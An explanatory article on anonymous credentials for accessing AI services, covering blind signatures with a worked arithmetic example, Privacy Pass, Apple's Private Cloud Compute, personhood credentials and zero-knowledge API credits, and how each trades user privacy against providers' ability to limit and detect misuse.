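One way is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s. Privacy Guides' *Privacy Pass* (2025) compares it to an envelope wrapped in carbon paper, with a window that shows the customer's account number. The company checks the account and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a slip inside that the company never sees.

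A computer does this with arithmetic. Suppose the company publishes the number *n* = 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power of 7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the original number.

The customer's software picks a random serial number, say 4, and a random blinding factor, say 2. Then:

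1. The software hides the serial number by calculating 4 × 2³ = 32, and sends 32 to the company.
2. The company checks the customer's account and signs: 32⁷ mod 33 = 32. (It returns the number it received only because the example is so small.)
3. The software removes the blinding factor by multiplying by 17, the inverse of 2, since 2 × 17 = 34 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 32 × 17 mod 33 = 16.

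The result is the signature the company would have produced by signing the 4 directly, because 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. It also passes the public check, because 16³ mod 33 = 4.

Later the customer presents 4 and 16 as a token. The company checks that the signature is genuine and stores the 4 so that nobody can use the token again. But its record of the signing contains only 32, which it can't match to this token. A customer with serial number 5 and blinding factor 7 would also have sent 32, because 5 × 7³ mod 33 = 32. Every serial number that shares no factor with 33 has a blinding factor that produces 32.

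Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer might eventually do the same to a real key. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that an attacker could then forge tokens but still couldn't link old tokens to the people who obtained them.

Privacy Pass is a standard way of using such tokens on the web. A user passes a check, such as a puzzle or a login, and receives a batch of tokens to use later. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company's systems handle billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Cloudflare acknowledges that it can't withdraw tokens it has already issued, so someone who receives 100 and starts causing trouble after using two can still use the other 98.

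### Putting the limit inside the credential

Someone who makes thousands of requests a day would need thousands of single-use tokens. One reusable credential can replace them if the user presents it through a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a cryptographer's introduction, gives the example of using a digital driving licence to prove that you are over 25 and live in the United States, but not in New York, without showing the licence.

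To limit a credential to *N* uses, the customer's software puts a secret key in the credential, which the issuer signs without learning the key. For each use, the software combines the key with a number from 1 to *N* to produce a random-looking serial number, and proves that it did so correctly. Reusing a number produces the same serial number, which the service will detect.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specified a credential with this kind of limit for Privacy Pass. The standards group abandoned the project on 22 July 2026 because it couldn't find an attractive version whose anonymity would withstand attacks by quantum computers, according to the public record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. An alternative by engineers at Google and Cloudflare, Anonymous Credit Tokens, is still an individual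 draft.

### Apple's system in practice

Apple's Private Cloud Compute combines a relay with blind signatures, and serves hundreds of millions of people. It handles tasks that are too demanding for Apple's own devices, such as summarising emails. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe how it separates the user from the request:

1. Apple's identity service checks that the user and device are eligible, and blindly signs a long-lasting token.
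2. The device uses this token to obtain a batch of single-use tokens, also blindly signed. It makes this exchange through another company's relay, which hides its IP address.
3. The device encrypts each request and sends it through the relay with a single-use token.

The computer that runs the model still has to read the request. Apple promises that in *Private Cloud Compute*, this computer deletes the request after answering and that not even Apple's administrators can look at it. The user's device sends data only after verifying that the computer is running software Apple has published.

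Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use this protocol, but found that the running system differed from the specification. Some single-use tokens worked more than once, and Apple's servers skipped some of the checks in the documentation. The computer that processed a request also received enough information to recognise other requests from the same device. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol.

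Apple can limit use without knowing who the user is. The researchers could make about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lasting token, and a slower check sometimes disabled a token for a month or more. Apple can also block a token, but it can't tell whose it is, so it presumably can't stop that person from getting another. Each encrypted request includes the long-lasting token so that Apple can use it to act against abuse, but Apple says it doesn't do so yet.

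Apple may need less monitoring than other AI companies because its service has fewer capabilities that people could misuse. The service had no general chat feature when the researchers tested it, and its model scored well below the leading models.

Google's Private AI Compute, which powers features such as suggestions on Pixel phones, also uses outside relays and anonymous tokens. The security firm NCC Group found a timing weakness in the relay that could unmask users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes individuals hard to pick out.

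### What monitoring loses

In their draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) explain that a website can use anonymous credentials to admit only programs that meet certain criteria and to limit how much each one does, but not to ban a particular program or audit its behaviour. They also warn that patterns of misuse become harder to detect, and that someone can collect several credentials if registration is easy.

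For an AI company, cheap credentials could undo much of the benefit of limits. Take Alibaba's distillation campaign, with its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If every credential allowed 100 requests a day, the operator would need

3,000,000 / 100 = 30,000

credentials. With fully unlinkable requests, catching one wouldn't lead the company to the other 29,999, as it might with ordinary accounts, or even to the other 99 requests made with the same credential.

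The company could still read the prompts, unless it used a system like Apple's. It might notice thousands of near-identical requests and refuse them, but it couldn't ban the sender. Misuse split into harmless-looking questions would be harder to notice, because nothing would show that the questions belonged together.

Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. Websites often spot a stolen login because one user appears too often or in unlikely places. Cryptography Engineering points out that anonymity defeats this check, since a thousand copies of one credential look like a thousand customers. Single-use tokens limit the damage, and tying a credential to a phone's security chip also helps. But an attacker who breaks into the least secure phone could copy its credential and use it everywhere.

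### Prompts can give people away

Anonymous prompts can still be linked to users, because what people write can identify them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with AI models, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous, and tried to match these to earlier conversations whose writers the AI company would know.

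The method correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people using coding agents, but for at most about 10% of people using a general chatbot. At the same setting, it wrongly matched 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on record. If an anonymous service had 1,000 chatbot users with earlier conversations on record and 1,000 without, the method would correctly identify about 100 people and wrongly match at least another 100. The coding result is much stronger, but it comes from only about 30 known users.

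Software that rewrote the prompts to hide names and writing style made little difference. Pham and colleagues could also group anonymous conversations by author, scoring 0.4 to 0.6 out of 1, against 0.1 to 0.3 for random guessing. A company might use such methods to look for coordinated misuse, but the methods would also expose people who had paid for anonymity and done nothing wrong.

### One credential per person

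*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted institution, such as a government, give each person at most one credential. The holder could use it to prove to any online service that they are a real person without revealing their name. They would have a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer could connect these pseudonyms, even by working together.

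A customer would keep the same pseudonym within one service, so an AI company could review all of that customer's requests together, as it does with an ordinary account, and a banned customer couldn't return under a new name. This would allow much more monitoring than unlinkable requests do. The operator in the example above would need the credentials of 30,000 people.

But people can sell or lend their credentials, and some would probably do it for a small sum. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution controls access, but a person might then get a credential from each. AI companies also couldn't warn one another about a banned customer by sharing the pseudonym, because other companies couldn't match it to any of their own customers. If a customer threatened violence, the company would have no name to give the police unless the conversation or a payment revealed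 it.

An older idea is to keep each customer's name on file, encrypted by the customer with a key divided among, say, five organisations, any three of which could recover the name together. This would let a company identify a dangerous user without learning everyone else's name. But three organisations could also expose a dissident, perhaps because a government forced them to. Decrypting names one at a time is also a poor way to find 30,000 coordinated accounts, and a name taken from a borrowed passport would identify the wrong person.

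*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) proposes a public block list instead. Users would prove in zero knowledge that they aren't on the list, without revealing who they are. However, to add someone, the list's operator has to know which entry is theirs, and the proof hides that.

### Deposits that users can lose

*ZK API Usage Credits*, published in February 2026 by Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, proposes using money to discourage abuse. A user would deposit money in a program on a public blockchain, then send API requests with proofs that the deposit covers them. Each request would use a numbered ticket at a fixed maximum price, and the company would refund whatever the request didn't use. At a maximum of 20 cents per request, a $100 deposit would cover 500 requests without refunds. If each request actually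 cost 5 cents, refunds would stretch the deposit to almost 2,000 requests.

Each ticket contains a trap for anyone who spends it twice. The user has a secret key *k*, and each ticket has its own secret number *a*. With every request, the user reveals one point on the line

*y* = *k* + *a* × *x*

where *x* depends on the text of the request. Suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is 3. A request with *x* = 2 gives *y* = 13, which isn't enough to find *k*, because many lines pass through one point. If the user spends the same ticket on a request with *x* = 5, *y* is 22. The two points show that *a* is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so *k* is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who learns *k* can take the deposit. With the company's records, they could also work out which earlier requests the user had made.

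The user would also put up a second deposit to cover misuse, such as asking for help with a weapon. The company could destroy this money but not keep it, so it wouldn't profit from false accusations. Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the blockchain program would find the right deposit, given that the design prevents anyone from matching requests to deposits. A wrongly accused user might also have to give up their anonymity to appeal. And a deposit small enough for ordinary customers wouldn't deter a large company that wanted to copy a model.

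In the discussion below the proposal, one participant said requests should be unlinkable so that an AI company can't connect someone's question about a local restaurant with their later question about overthrowing the Iranian government. Others doubted that large AI companies would accept anonymous customers. A former machine learning engineer pointed out that the length and timing of answers could be used to link requests again. Another participant noted that the deposit is public, so observers could see that its owner was paying for private AI before the owner asked anything.

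### What is available for AI users

| Design | Who learns the identity | Who learns the IP address | Who can read the request | Can anyone limit, ban or identify the user? | Status for AI access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious HTTP alone | The service, if the request contains a login or API key | The relay | The service | The service can do all three through the login; without one, only the relay can limit or block an address | In use as part of larger systems |
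| Privacy Pass tokens | The issuer, if it checks identity | The service, unless there is a relay | The service | Limit only | In use as part of larger systems |
| Rate-limited credential | The issuer, if it checks identity | The service, unless there is a relay | The service | Limit only | Drafts |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's identity service | The relay; the identity service may see it at setup | The computer running the model | Limit, and block a token, but not identify | In use |
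| Personhood credential | The issuer | The service, unless there is a relay | The service | Limit and ban under a pseudonym, but not identify | Proposal |
| Name locked with a shared key | The issuer; the key holders if enough cooperate | The service, unless there is a relay | The service | Limit and identify; banning depends on the design | Proposal |
| Zero-knowledge API credits | Nobody, unless the deposit gives it away | The service, unless there is a relay | The service | Limit, and take a deposit; double spending exposes the deposit's owner | Proposal with a partial demonstration |

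People who want to use other companies' models anonymously can go through an intermediary. The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, a working chat app, uses blind signatures to get a new access key for each session, so the AI company can't link one session to the next. Pham and colleagues list several commercial services that forward prompts without the user's details. These intermediaries can't easily give the AI company the stable label for each user that OpenAI recommends without making sessions linkable again.

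More websites may soon accept anonymous credentials. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced it was developing Private Access Control Tokens with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify, to help websites distinguish welcome visitors from abusive ones. The title of rud.is' *The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) sums up one objection, that a few large companies would decide whom to trust. Cloudflare itself had warned in April that websites could start demanding proof of other things, such as an approved device, which would exclude people with older devices.

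Private systems may also start to run more capable models. Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri* reports that Apple plans to improve its voice assistant with Google's Gemini models, running partly on Private Cloud Compute. The more these models can do, the harder it will be for Apple to rely on request limits.
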